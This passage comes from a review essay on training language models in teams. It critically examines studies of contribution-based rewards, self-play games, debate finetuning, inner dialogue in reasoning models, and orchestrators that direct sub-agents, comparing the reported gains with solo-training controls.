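| A | 75 | 79 | +1 |
| B | 70 | 78 | +2 |
| C | 55 | 72 | +8 |
| D | 60 | 83 | −3 |

Model A is the strongest alone, but the others can solve almost everything it can. Model C is the weakest, but it solves some problems that the others cannot. Model D causes the team to get answers wrong.

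Feng and colleagues calculated each model's contribution in five pools of models, using twelve tests and twelve ways of combining models. These methods fall into three families. Some send each question to one model, some have the models exchange messages, and some train the models or another component for use in the combination. In 12 of the 15 pairings of pool and family, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between a model's solo score and its contribution. In the other three, the relationship was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.29.

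This is a good reason not to choose team members by their solo scores, but it is weaker evidence that collaboration is a separate skill. A model can contribute because it has knowledge the others lack, as Model C does, without being good at working with them. When a system sends each question to a single model, the models may not interact. The analysis also pools results from different tests, so a high solo score may only mean that the test was easy. In that case, the model's partners would probably do well without it too.

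The measure gives two identical models on a team a contribution of zero, because removing either one leaves the team's performance unchanged, even if the team depends on what they know. The Shapley value, a standard measure from game theory, avoids this by averaging what a model adds over every order in which the team could assemble. Suppose the whole team is two identical models that each solve 60 problems. Each adds 60 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 30. Feng and colleagues calculated both measures for one small pool and found a correlation of 0.66 between them, but a rank correlation of only 0.42. They may therefore have missed some real relationships.

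### One learner among frozen partners

In a second study, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 27B in a team with three larger models, gpt-oss-120b, kimi-k3 and nemotron-3.5-lightning, whose weights they froze. They rewarded Qwen based on the score of the team's final answer, whether or not Qwen's own answer was right.

The aim was to reward the learner for its contribution, meaning the team's score minus the average its partners would score without it. Because the partners are frozen, that average is the same for every attempt at a question. GRPO subtracts the mean reward for a question from each attempt's reward, so the partners' average cancels out. Rewarding the learner's contribution is therefore equivalent to rewarding the team's result, and there is no need to run the partners alone. Suppose the team succeeds in three of four attempts, scoring 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the partners alone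 would average 0.5. The learner's contributions are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting that mean gives 0.25, −0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, the same numbers as subtracting the team's mean of 0.75 from its scores.

The researchers used debate and two other ways of combining the models. In LLM-Blender, every model writes an answer, a ranker orders them, and another step merges the best. SLM-MUX runs several models in parallel and produces a final answer from their outputs. The eight tests included answering science questions, writing faster programs for graphics chips, and designing drug molecules.

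For comparison, Feng and colleagues put differently prepared versions of the 27-billion-parameter model into the same team. They trained two versions for solo correctness, one with GRPO and one with a related algorithm called DAPO. A third got only an instruction explaining how the team worked, and a fourth learned to imitate its own messages from the team's successful runs. These are the team's average scores over the eight tests:

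| Version of the 27B model | LLM-Blender | Debate | SLM-MUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.2 | 57.4 | 59.2 |
| Trained alone with GRPO | 58.7 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Trained alone with DAPO | 58.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 |
| Given an instruction | 58.8 | 59.5 | 60.6 |
| Trained to imitate successful runs | 57.7 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Trained in the team | 62.0 | 61.4 | 64.6 |

The model trained in the team had the best score in 21 of the 24 combinations of test and method, and it improved on the untrained model in all 24. Results on single tests are less conclusive because some tests were small, and the 95% confidence interval for its score was entirely above the untrained model's score in only 11 of the 24. The averages are more reliable, and on average it beat the best alternative by 3.2 points in LLM-Blender, 1.1 in debate and 3.6 in SLM-MUX. The instruction alone produced between a quarter and a half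 of the gain, so training may have worked partly by getting the model to use abilities it already had.

Solo training sometimes lowered the team's score while raising the model's own. On MMLU-ProX, a set of multiple-choice questions in many languages, DAPO raised the model's solo score by 6.2 points, from 75.8% to 82.0%. The same training lowered the SLM-MUX team's score by 3.6 points, from 85.6% to 82.0%. GRPO raised the solo score by 2.6 points and lowered the team's by the same amount. With 500 questions, each of these scores has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the losses could be partly chance. Solo training usually helped the team, in 19 of the 24 combinations with GRPO and 21 with DAPO.

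### A better teammate or a better model

Training in the team also raised the model's solo score in 21 of 24 cases, by an average of 5.3 points, although the reward never depended directly on the model's own answer. This complicates the main result, because a model that answers more questions correctly would probably help any team.

The problem is greatest for LLM-Blender. When tested alone, the model trained in that team averaged 54.7 and the model trained alone with GRPO averaged 52.6, so greater individual strength may explain part of the first model's lead in the team. SLM-MUX provides clearer evidence. The model trained in that team averaged 52.3 when tested alone, almost the same as the GRPO model's 52.6. But the team scored 64.6 with the team-trained model and 60.3 with the GRPO model, so something besides solo accuracy must have improved.

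Feng and colleagues looked for that change in the teams' answers, partly by measuring how often the team got a question wrong that the 27-billion-parameter model had answered correctly alone. Training in the team reduced this slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0% of questions in LLM-Blender, from 5.1% to 3.6% in debate and from 4.9% to 3.7% in SLM-MUX.

On one chemistry question, all three partners were right, but the team adopted the untrained model's wrong answer. After training, the model agreed with its partners and the team was right. The researchers cite this as better collaboration, though it would also have happened if the model had learned the answer. Another example suggests that training changed how the model communicates. Its answer to a chemistry question shrank from 34,350 characters to 4,059, which should make it much easier for the merging step to use.

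The researchers also tested whether the gains carried over to new situations by giving versions trained on theorem questions and on drug design two unfamiliar tests in LLM-Blender. The version trained in the team raised the team's score by 7.5 points on olympiad problems and by 4.8 on questions in computational biology. On the olympiad problems, the version trained alone with GRPO lowered the team's score by 20 points, and the one trained alone with DAPO lowered it by 25. The olympiad set has only 40 problems, so the gain amounts to three problems and the losses to eight and ten.

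Models trained in LLM-Blender also helped when combined in two ways they had not been trained with. On the graphics-chip test, they raised the team's score by 9.6 points in mixture-of-agents and by 6.3 points in a method that searches for the best roles and connections. These gains make it less likely that the models had learned only a trick that works in LLM-Blender.

Feng and colleagues also replaced the three partners with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, and training in the team again worked best. It raised the graphics-chip score from 17.4 to 25.4 and the score on a genetics test from 4.4 to 5.5. But they retrained the model with these partners, so the result shows that the method works with stronger models. It does not show whether a trained model can adjust to partners it did not train with. Because the partners were frozen, they could not help invent a private code,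 but the learner may still have adapted to their particular behavior.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zeng and colleagues recommend trying single-agent training first, while Feng and colleagues found it clearly second best. The two studies trained models with very different partners. The models in Zeng's teams all started as the same small model, so they were likely to find the same problems hard, and a voter could help the team most by becoming more accurate, which is what single-agent training teaches. Feng's learner worked with three larger models from other families. It could earn more reward by being right where they were wrong, or by writing answers that the rest of the system could use, and single-agent training rewards neither.

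In both studies, a learner got full credit for a wrong answer if the team succeeded anyway. But in Zeng's teams every role was learning from this noisy signal at once, while Feng's partners stayed the same throughout. Some of Feng's tests also gave partial credit, whereas Zeng's problems were all marked right or wrong. In Feng's study, gains over the untrained model averaged 27% of the starting score on the three tests that ran the team's output or graded a ranking, and 7.4% on the five that checked an answer against a key.

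Much of the remaining difference between the results comes from the choice of comparison. Feng and colleagues kept the team fixed and changed how one member had trained. In the same kind of comparison, Zeng's answer-and-check team with separate policies also scored higher on mathematics, by 3 to 9 points. Its lead shrank or disappeared when the model trained alone was given retries, a longer answer or a simple vote. Feng and colleagues did not report giving their solo-trained model similar help, so their lead of 1 to 4 points might shrink too.

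Feng's comparison is more relevant to a developer who must use a fixed team of different models, while Zeng's is more relevant to one who can replace the team with a single model that writes a longer answer.

### Partners that do not learn

Feng's results count against Yuan and colleagues' view that cooperation emerges only when every agent learns at the same time. Feng's learner trained with three partners that never changed, yet it became more useful to the team than a model trained alone, even when the models were combined in ways it had not practised. A defender of Yuan and colleagues' view could reply that a model can be useful to a team without genuinely cooperating. That reply is somewhat persuasive for LLM-Blender and SLM-MUX, where a team can improve because one member's answers complement the others, with little or no conversation.

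Of the three methods, only debate has models read and respond to one another, so it should give the most practice at adjusting to a partner. Yet it produced the smallest lead over solo training, at 1.1 points. If responsive partners were the main source of the benefit, we would expect debate to have the largest lead, although three methods are too few to establish a pattern.

Feng and colleagues did not also train the partners, so their study cannot show whether co-training would have added more. Zeng and colleagues trained all the roles together but did not test the answer-and-check team with one role frozen. An experiment that compared all three kinds of training in the same team, with equal practice for each, would show whether it matters that the partners learn too.

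## Whether skills learned together carry over to a model working alone

Training with others would be worth more if it also made a model better at working alone. The evidence so far is mixed. Training on hide-and-seek gave agents at best a slight head start on some new tasks, and Park and colleagues' debaters were no more accurate alone after training, but the model in *Compositional RL* gained 5.3 points. Other researchers have tested this more directly by training language models on simple games against copies of themselves, then giving them mathematics and science questions to answer alone.

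### Games against a copy

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card form of poker), and a negotiation game about trading resources. Each model received a reward only when a game ended: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training included no mathematics problems.

The player who moves first at noughts and crosses wins more often, so a win in that position is weaker evidence of good play. The method allows for this by keeping a running average of the reward for each game and each side:

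advantage = reward − average reward for that side in that game

A player's advantage is its reward minus its average reward. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth 1 gives the first player an advantage of 0.6 and the second an advantage of 1.4. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

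These are average scores on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, with each model working alone. The middle column is for models that learned to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B:

| Model | Before training | After copying expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
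| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

This is spillover, and it is large for the first three models. Those are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The other two had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. A base model often scores lower because it rambles or doesn't state a clear answer, and many kinds of reinforcement learning correct this. Some of the larger gains may therefore have come from learning to answer concisely and clearly, which does not require an opponent.

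Most of the benefit also came from one game, Kuhn poker. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4% after training on it alone, so negotiation and noughts and crosses together added about one percentage point.

### Opponents that never improve

To find out whether the opponent had to improve too, Liu, Yu and colleagues trained the model against three fixed opponents. One moved at random, and the others were Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against random moves failed completely. Against the other two, the model improved at first and then levelled off, and it gained less on the reasoning tests than it did from self-play.

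The researchers concluded that the learner was exploiting weaknesses in the fixed opponents instead of learning to reason. They note that its win rate against Gemini rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, while the self-play model always won about half its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. But a learner that was truly improving would also beat a fixed opponent more and more often, and nearly identical players should split their games evenly.

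Given the win rate of 0%, a simpler explanation may be that a learner that loses every game gets the same reward whatever it does, so it has little to learn from. Self-play avoids this because both sides are equally strong, but playing against frozen copies saved at different stages of training could avoid it too. The comparison is good evidence that training against one unchanging opponent works poorly, but not that the opponent has to be learning at the same time.

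### Habits of reasoning in games and mathematics

Liu, Yu and colleagues also looked for habits that the model used in both games and mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. These are the shares that contained each habit late in training:

| Habit | Games | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Working through cases one by one | 72% | 71% |
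| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising patterns | 35% | 45% |

In one poker game, the model held the lowest card and its opponent had bet. It worked out that folding would lose one chip and calling would lose two, so it folded. It also went case by case in a mathematics problem, solving the equation for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Expected-value calculations were much rarer in mathematics, as one would expect if the model used them only where they were useful.

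The habits became more common in games as the model's mathematics scores rose, which fits the idea that they carried over. But working through cases is also a standard way to solve mathematics problems, and a model trained alone on such problems might learn it just as readily. The analysis therefore doesn't show that the model needed an opponent to learn these habits.

### The same models alone and in teams

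A model trained on games might also become a better team member. Yuan, Xu and colleagues tested this in *MARSHAL* (2025) with Qwen3-4B, which could already reason at length. They trained it by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. Three specialist versions of the model each learned one game, and a generalist version learned all three.

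The researchers then tested each model alone and in two kinds of team, without further training. In the debate, one side defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a judge decides. In AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, an assistant proposes an answer and a second agent responds. These are average scores on seven tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

| Training | Alone | Debate | AutoGen |
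|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen3-4B | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| SPIRAL | 63.8 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| Noughts and crosses | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The generalist gained 2.1 points working alone, 3.5 in debate and 3.0 in AutoGen. The model trained with SPIRAL's method, which uses only competitive games, gained 3.0 points alone but less than 1 in either team setting. If these differences are real, a model can get better at reasoning without getting much better at working with others.

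The first column cannot be compared directly with the other two because the researchers used different evaluation programs for single models and teams. The untrained model appears to score 11.7 points higher in debate than alone, but 10.2 of those points come from two multiple-choice tests, where its scores rose by 41 and 30 points. Debate rarely helps that much, so the programs probably handled the answers differently.

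On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the generalist's score fell from 39.4% to 34.8% when it worked alone but rose from 37.9% to 45.5% in debate. Even allowing for the different programs, it is hard to explain both changes by the model getting better at science. Yuan, Xu and colleagues also classified the debates' failures on these questions. Interaction failures, such as ignoring another agent or wandering off the task, fell by 11.5 percentage points, while problems such as bad formatting and repetition fell by about 7. The training seems to have improved how the model took part in debates.

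### Whether cooperative games teach cooperation

Yuan, Xu and colleagues report that training on competitive games helped most in debate and training on cooperative games helped most in AutoGen. The table supports the claim about debate, where the specialists in noughts and crosses and in poker both beat the Hanabi specialist. There is less support for the claim about AutoGen, because the poker specialist did as well there as the Hanabi specialist.

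A better test compared the full generalist with a version trained without Hanabi. The version without Hanabi scored 80.3 in AutoGen, 1.8 points lower, and 75.2 in debate, 0.7 points lower. This is the expected pattern, but three questions on two small mathematics competitions account for 1.3 of the 1.8 points. The model trained on both competitive games also did worse in AutoGen than the one trained only on poker, so differences of about a point may be noise.

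The researchers also trained specialists against fixed expert opponents. The noughts-and-crosses specialist became better at that game than the self-play version but worse at Connect Four and Hanabi. The poker specialist scored zero on every other game, including a second form of poker, which suggests it may have stopped making valid moves. As in SPIRAL, each learner faced a single opponent, so the result does not rule out that training against a varied set of frozen opponents could teach skills that carry over.

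None of these comparisons includes a Qwen3-4B model given the same amount of reinforcement learning on problems it solved alone. The results therefore show that games can improve a model's teamwork, but not that solo training would have improved it less.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the win

A reward for winning does not distinguish reasoning that would be useful elsewhere from tricks that work only in the game. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, kept SPIRAL's games and self-play but had GPT-4 score the model's reasoning:

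adjusted advantage = game advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The first score, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning uses general ideas such as probability instead of knowledge specific to the game. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning deepens and adapts over successive turns. If a win has a game advantage of 1, the adjusted advantage is 1.2 when the reasoning is fully general and develops well, and 0 when it is entirely specific to the game and does not develop.

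Oddly, the formula penalizes the model more for losing with good reasoning than with bad. A loss with a game advantage of −1 becomes −0.8 if the reasoning was general and developed well, but 0 if it was all lore and did not develop.

Feng, Yin and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Base and reran SPIRAL with its published code for comparison. On the eight tests that SPIRAL used, the untrained model averaged 33.1%, SPIRAL 37.5% and STRATAGEM 43.3%. SPIRAL's gain of 4.4 points was less than half the 10.5 that its own researchers reported. Differences in hardware settings, length of training or scoring could explain the gap, but it makes the original figure a less reliable guide to how much spillover to expect.

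Adding scores for reasoning to the reward raised SPIRAL's result by 5.8 points, more than self-play had gained in the rerun. About 4 of those points come from 11 questions in three small mathematics competitions. Still, the improvement came from changing the reward, since the opponent was still the same kind of copy of the model.

The prompts also help explain how games could raise mathematics scores. Both the game prompt and the mathematics prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, so playing the games also gave it practice with the test format.

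### The game or the other player

Games may teach reasoning even without an opponent. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on two simple tasks. In one of them, Rotation, the model had no opponent and was shown two views of an object to decide whether the object had turned by 90° or 180°.

The other task used Snake, in which two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board. A separate small network controlled both snakes, and a program rewarded the language model for correctly naming the best and worst next moves in recorded positions. Although the game has two players, this was single-agent training, because the model did not play during training and nothing it did could affect either snake.

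These are the model's average scores on image-based tests:

| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | Spatial arithmetic | College subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 | 45.7 |
| Snake | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 | 46.2 |
| Rotation | 49.3 | 57.9 | 80.7 | 45.9 |
| Both | 50.6 | 57.1 | 81.7 | 47.7 |

Rotation helped about as much as Snake. The gains of 2 to 3 points in mathematics are similar to those of the two SPIRAL models that were already past the base stage. The large gain in spatial arithmetic probably has little to do with games, since a version of the same model trained on mathematics problems scored 79.3 on those tests.

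The model had to learn the tasks to benefit. When Xie and colleagues trained it on Snake with random labels for the best and worst moves, it averaged 49.4 on the first three groups of tests, almost the same as the untrained model's 49.1. With correct labels, it averaged 62.3. When they instead trained the model to imitate correct answers on the same Snake data, its average fell to 47.2.

That last result suggests another explanation for the 4.8-point gap between SPIRAL's self-play model and the model trained on expert games. The self-play model was trained with reinforcement learning, while the other learned by imitation, so the gap may reflect this difference in method rather than any effect of the opponent.

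A cleaner control would use the same base model and the same games. One copy would learn by self-play. A second would see positions recorded during that self-play, choose a move in each, and get a reward based on how good the move was. A program can calculate this exactly for noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker. Both copies would get the same number of positions, tokens and updates, then take the same tests alone. If the second copy did as well as the first, the game would explain the gain. If the first did better, researchers could add a third copy that played against saved versions of the model, to see whether the opponent had to be learning too.

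### Learning from a team's transcripts

A model can also learn from a team's work without training in the team. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), Subramaniam, Du and colleagues had three copies of a model debate 500 problems and treated the majority's final answer as correct. Their full method turns the copies into specialists. Some learn to write first answers by training on their own successful attempts, and others learn to revise answers by training on debates that ended well.

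The researchers also trained a single model on the successful answers from the debates, then tested it both alone and in every seat of a debate. This gives all four cells of the basic test for their training method. These are the results for Phi-3, a 4-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics:

| | Tested alone | Tested in debate |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained** | 45.6% | 53.4% |
| **Trained on debate answers** | 50.2% | 56.8% |

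The trained model gained 4.6 points when working alone. The full method with separate specialists reached 58.8% in debate. Training on debate answers raised solo scores in 11 of 12 pairings of four models with three sets of problems. The average gain across all 12 was 4.2 points, though many of the individual gains are within the margin of error.

Solo training can produce gains at least as large as this spillover. Subramaniam and colleagues also tested STaR, an earlier method in which a model attempts problems alone, tries again with a hint when it fails, and learns from its successful solutions. STaR did better than the single model trained on debate answers in 7 of the 9 cases with results for both. But STaR had the advantage of using the correct answers and training for several rounds, so the comparison does not show that debate answers are worse training material.

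Specialisation seems to matter more over repeated training. Over five rounds, a team of specialised Phi-3 models improved from 58.8% to 66.0%, while a single model trained repeatedly on debate answers stopped improving after the first round and then got worse. The single model's answers also became more alike. The team's advantage depends on keeping several models.

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to give a single model the benefits of a debate among several. In their main experiments, five copies of a large model debated each problem, and the researchers kept transcripts that reached the right answer, favouring those in which an agent corrected its own mistake. They then used three methods to train smaller models: imitation of the reasoning, imitation of several different solutions to each problem, and reinforcement learning in which a second model scored each step.

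On average, the three methods raised the smaller models' solo accuracy by 4.8%, nearly to the level of a live debate. Reinforcement learning gave the most consistent gains. Accuracy rose by an average of 4% to 6% on problems like those in training and 1% to 3% on other kinds. Adding more transcripts did not help by itself, and the quality of the model scoring the steps mattered more than the size of the model being trained.

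The debaters were much larger than the models learning from them, so the smaller models might have gained as much from solutions that one large model wrote alone. Luo and colleagues mainly compared their trained models with untrained ones and with debate, and neither comparison tests this. Even if the debates did add something, the smaller models learned from records of them without taking part, so they did not need to practise with a partner to gain their skills.

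### Inner dialogue in models trained alone

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that training a model alone can produce something like teamwork inside it, which is the converse of spillover. They compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, with related models that had not. All of the models worked alone on 8,262 problems.

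Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the reasoning for four features of conversation: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. For texts of similar length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and answer its own questions, 21 points more likely to change perspective, and 19 points more likely to reconcile different views. When asked to rewrite a sentence, for example, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a phrase and then objected that it "adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original".

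Gemini also estimated how many voices there were and what each was like, and found more varied personalities and expertise in the reasoning models. To check that it could tell voices apart, the researchers gave it transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely tracked the true numbers (a correlation of 0.86). This shows that it can separate real people, but it may still count one writer who changes their mind as two people disagreeing.

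The researchers then tested whether the conversational style affects accuracy. In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, they found an internal feature that becomes active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening it while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. But strengthening the feature also made the model check its work and abandon bad approaches more often. An expression of surprise may simply prompt the model to recheck its work, which would help whether or not it is simulating a conversation.

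In a training experiment that bears more directly on the claim, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B alone on the same kind of puzzle, with 90% of the reward for accuracy and 10% for format. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%. Its reasoning also came to include more questions to itself and more conflict between ideas, although the reward did not depend on either. By step 120, Gemini identified two voices in the reasoning, one trying combinations and the other considering whether the puzzle could be solved. The reasoning reconciled different views barely more often than before, so the voices mostly competed.

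Before reinforcement learning, the researchers also trained some models to imitate either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen model trained on dialogues reached about 38% accuracy, and the one trained on monologues reached 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. The Qwen model that skipped the imitation training eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, so dialogue made learning faster for that model but was not essential. A single larger model wrote every speaker's part in the dialogues.

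These results are evidence against the claim that a model needs joint training to develop the habit of raising objections and considering alternatives. The Qwen model did this more and more as it trained without a partner. It may have already learned the habit from human writing, in which case training made it more frequent instead of creating it, but joint training was unnecessary either way.

The results are much weaker evidence about the three skills at the center of this debate. Inner voices share one context, so none of them has a fact that the others lack. They also share one goal and one set of weights, so none has to adjust to a stranger or agree with a rival on who does what. A model could be excellent at arguing with itself and still fail to ask a partner for information. In CooperBench, GPT-5 did much worse in pairs than alone, even though it is a reasoning model. To test whether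 inner dialogue prepares a model for real partners, researchers could take a model at several stages of solo training and place copies of it in hidden-profile tasks. If the copies shared more of their private facts as the inner dialogue increased, that would be much stronger evidence against the need to train agents together.

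## Training models to direct teams of agents

The orchestrator workflow that Zeng and colleagues tested had a fixed number of workers with fixed jobs. Other researchers train the orchestrator to decide whether to split a task and how many sub-agents to create, write their instructions, and combine their results. The Decoder describes a demonstration in which Moonshot AI asked its model Kimi K2.5 to find the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 niches. The model created 100 sub-agents, which did the research in parallel, and put their findings in one table.

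Directing sub-agents is the closest that trained language models come to working out roles, but the orchestrator assigns the roles, and sub-agents cannot turn down a job or propose a different one. The orchestrator does get some practice at the other two skills. A sub-agent knows only what the orchestrator passes to it, so the orchestrator has to work out what each one needs to know. It also has to notice when a reply is poor and ask again.

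### Who learns

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes training that updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents are frozen copies from earlier stages of training, and the orchestrator treats their replies as observations, much like results from a search engine.

Moonshot froze the sub-agents to avoid two familiar problems of joint training, credit assignment and instability. It did not report a comparison run, with sub-agents that also learned, that would show how serious these problems are in this setup.

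*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained the orchestrator and sub-agents together, as a shared policy with 4 billion parameters. Every agent's messages get the same advantage, based on the team's result. The researchers acknowledge that this reward cannot separate a badly planned search from a badly executed one. Letting sub-agents create their own sub-agents severely destabilised training, so the researchers had to prevent it.

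Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, did allow sub-agents to delegate further. They also used a shared policy, but they scored each agent on its own task:

reward = own success + λ × (share of its sub-agents that succeeded)

If λ is 0.4, an agent that completes its task with four sub-agents, three of which succeed, earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. The sub-agent that failed earns nothing, even though the team succeeded. In a crafting game, teams trained by scoring each agent on its own task succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 79% when every agent received the orchestrator's reward. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), which builds on this method, reports that splitting tasks, solving them and evaluating the results each need their own training signal.

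### Needless and sham delegation

An orchestrator can fail by doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". It can also create many sub-agents without dividing the work in any useful way. Moonshot's reward addresses both failures:

reward = quality of the result + λ₁ × (bonus for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished)

The first bonus encourages the orchestrator to try delegating, and the second discourages it from assigning unproductive jobs. The weights on both bonuses fall to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

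Moonshot also limits the number of "critical steps" in each task. At each stage, it counts the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 4, 6 and 10, the stage counts as 11 critical steps, although the agents took 21 in all. Adding a fourth sub-agent with a trivial job doesn't lower the count, but splitting the ten-step job evenly between two sub-agents lowers it to 7.

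Critical steps measure waiting time, not computation. A hundred sub-agents that each take ten steps in parallel count the same as one that takes ten steps, so giving a team and a single agent the same number of critical steps does not give them equal compute.

Gandhi and colleagues gave a model a delegation bonus based on the number of sub-agents that succeeded instead of the share that did. The model launched more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary jobs, and its success rate collapsed after 40 training steps. In most of their experiments they set the bonus to zero, because the model already delegated often enough before training to learn from it.

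### Teams against single agents

These are Moonshot's results for Kimi K2.5 working alone and directing a team. In BrowseComp, the model has to find facts that are hard to locate on the web, and in WideSearch, it has to compile tables of information about many items. The third test is Moonshot's own.

| Test | Alone | Alone, clearing its history when full | Directing a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 74.9% | 78.4% |
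| WideSearch | 72.7% | – | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6% | – | 58.3% |

On BrowseComp, the team gained 17.8 points, but the model working alone gained 14.3 when the software discarded the model's history each time its context filled up. Most of the benefit on that test may therefore come from a fresh context. Moonshot designed its own test to reward parallel work, so the large gain there is less surprising.

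Moonshot did not report scores on these tests for a control model trained alone on the same prompts, or for the team before the orchestrator was trained. A chart shows that accuracy and parallelism both rose during training, so the orchestrator improved on its training tasks. But the test scores don't show how much of the team's performance came from that improvement and how much came from running more agents.

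Later versions allow larger teams. The Kimi website lists up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Moonshot reports up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. The survey takes these figures from product material and does not treat them as a reproducible training result, so they add no evidence about what the model learned in training.

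Xu and colleagues did train a single-agent control, on the same data and with the same search tools. Half of the training tasks asked for a table, such as one listing New Zealand's national parks with the year and area of each. These are the scores on WideSearch, which combine how many of the cells a system filled were right and how many of the right cells it found:

| | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
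| **Untrained** | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| **Trained alone** | 28.1% | not tested |
| **Trained together** | not tested | 40.0% |

The trained team beat the trained single agent by 11.9 points, but the untrained team already beat the untrained single agent by 11.1. Training raised the team's score by 8.8 points and the single agent's by 8.0. Nearly all of the team's lead therefore comes from working as a team rather than from joint training. On seven sets of ordinary factual questions, training helped the single agent slightly more, raising its score by 8.7 points compared with 7.7 for the team. Testing a team with the model trained alone in every role would have shown how much joint training added.

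The team also did far more work per task, averaging 91 turns and 158 searches and page visits, while the trained single agent averaged 7 turns and about 8.5 searches and page visits. The single agent had learned to stop early, since it was allowed 50 turns in training. It could make only one search or page visit per turn, while each sub-agent could make five. The team's advantage was breadth, because it looked at far more pages. Neither system could reliably complete a table. The team got every cell right in only 0.4% of its attempts, and the single agent did so in 0.3%.

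Xu and colleagues also mixed trained and untrained models within the team. Using the trained model only as the orchestrator, or only as the sub-agents, improved the score by similar amounts, and using it in both roles worked best. These results show that both roles benefit from training. Xu and colleagues go further and conclude that the roles must be trained together, but two models trained separately might have done as well, since a sub-agent mostly searches, which a model can practise alone.

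There is some evidence that the team also got better at delegating. The trained team kept improving as it grew to ten sub-agents, whereas the untrained team did worse, perhaps because its orchestrator could not reconcile the sub-agents' conflicting replies.

### When more attempts are not enough

Gandhi and colleagues provide the best evidence that training a model to delegate can beat solo training. In their crafting game, an agent makes an item from ingredients that it may first have to make from other ingredients. They trained one model to work alone and another to delegate, using only recipes four to six levels deep. The single agent had enough context for every task. These are the success rates:

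| Depth of the recipe | Trained alone | Trained to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 levels | 97% | 100% |
| 4–6 levels | 87% | 98% |
| 7–9 levels | 20% | 88% |

Much of the benefit of debate disappeared when single agents had the same compute, but the team's advantage here remained under a similar control. The single agent got up to 25 attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt worked. Repeated attempts help little when a model cannot keep a long plan on track, and the agent still solved only 48% of the deepest recipes while taking about twice as many steps as the team.

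A second experiment used transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, each at least 55,000 tokens long. The model trained to delegate scored 0.32 out of 1, and the model trained alone scored 0.20. The model trained alone again scored 0.20 when the researchers placed it in a fixed workflow, in which each agent reads one section and passes a summary to the next.

This is close to a same-structure comparison, but the two workflows differed. The model trained alone could not launch sub-agents, so the result does not show how much of the lead came from training and how much from having that option. The comparison would also have been fairer if the single agent had been trained with a context long enough to hold a whole transcript. Its training context held only 32,000 tokens, so it learned to search for particular words and phrases instead, and it kept doing this in the test, where it had room for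 256,000 tokens.

### Speed and cost

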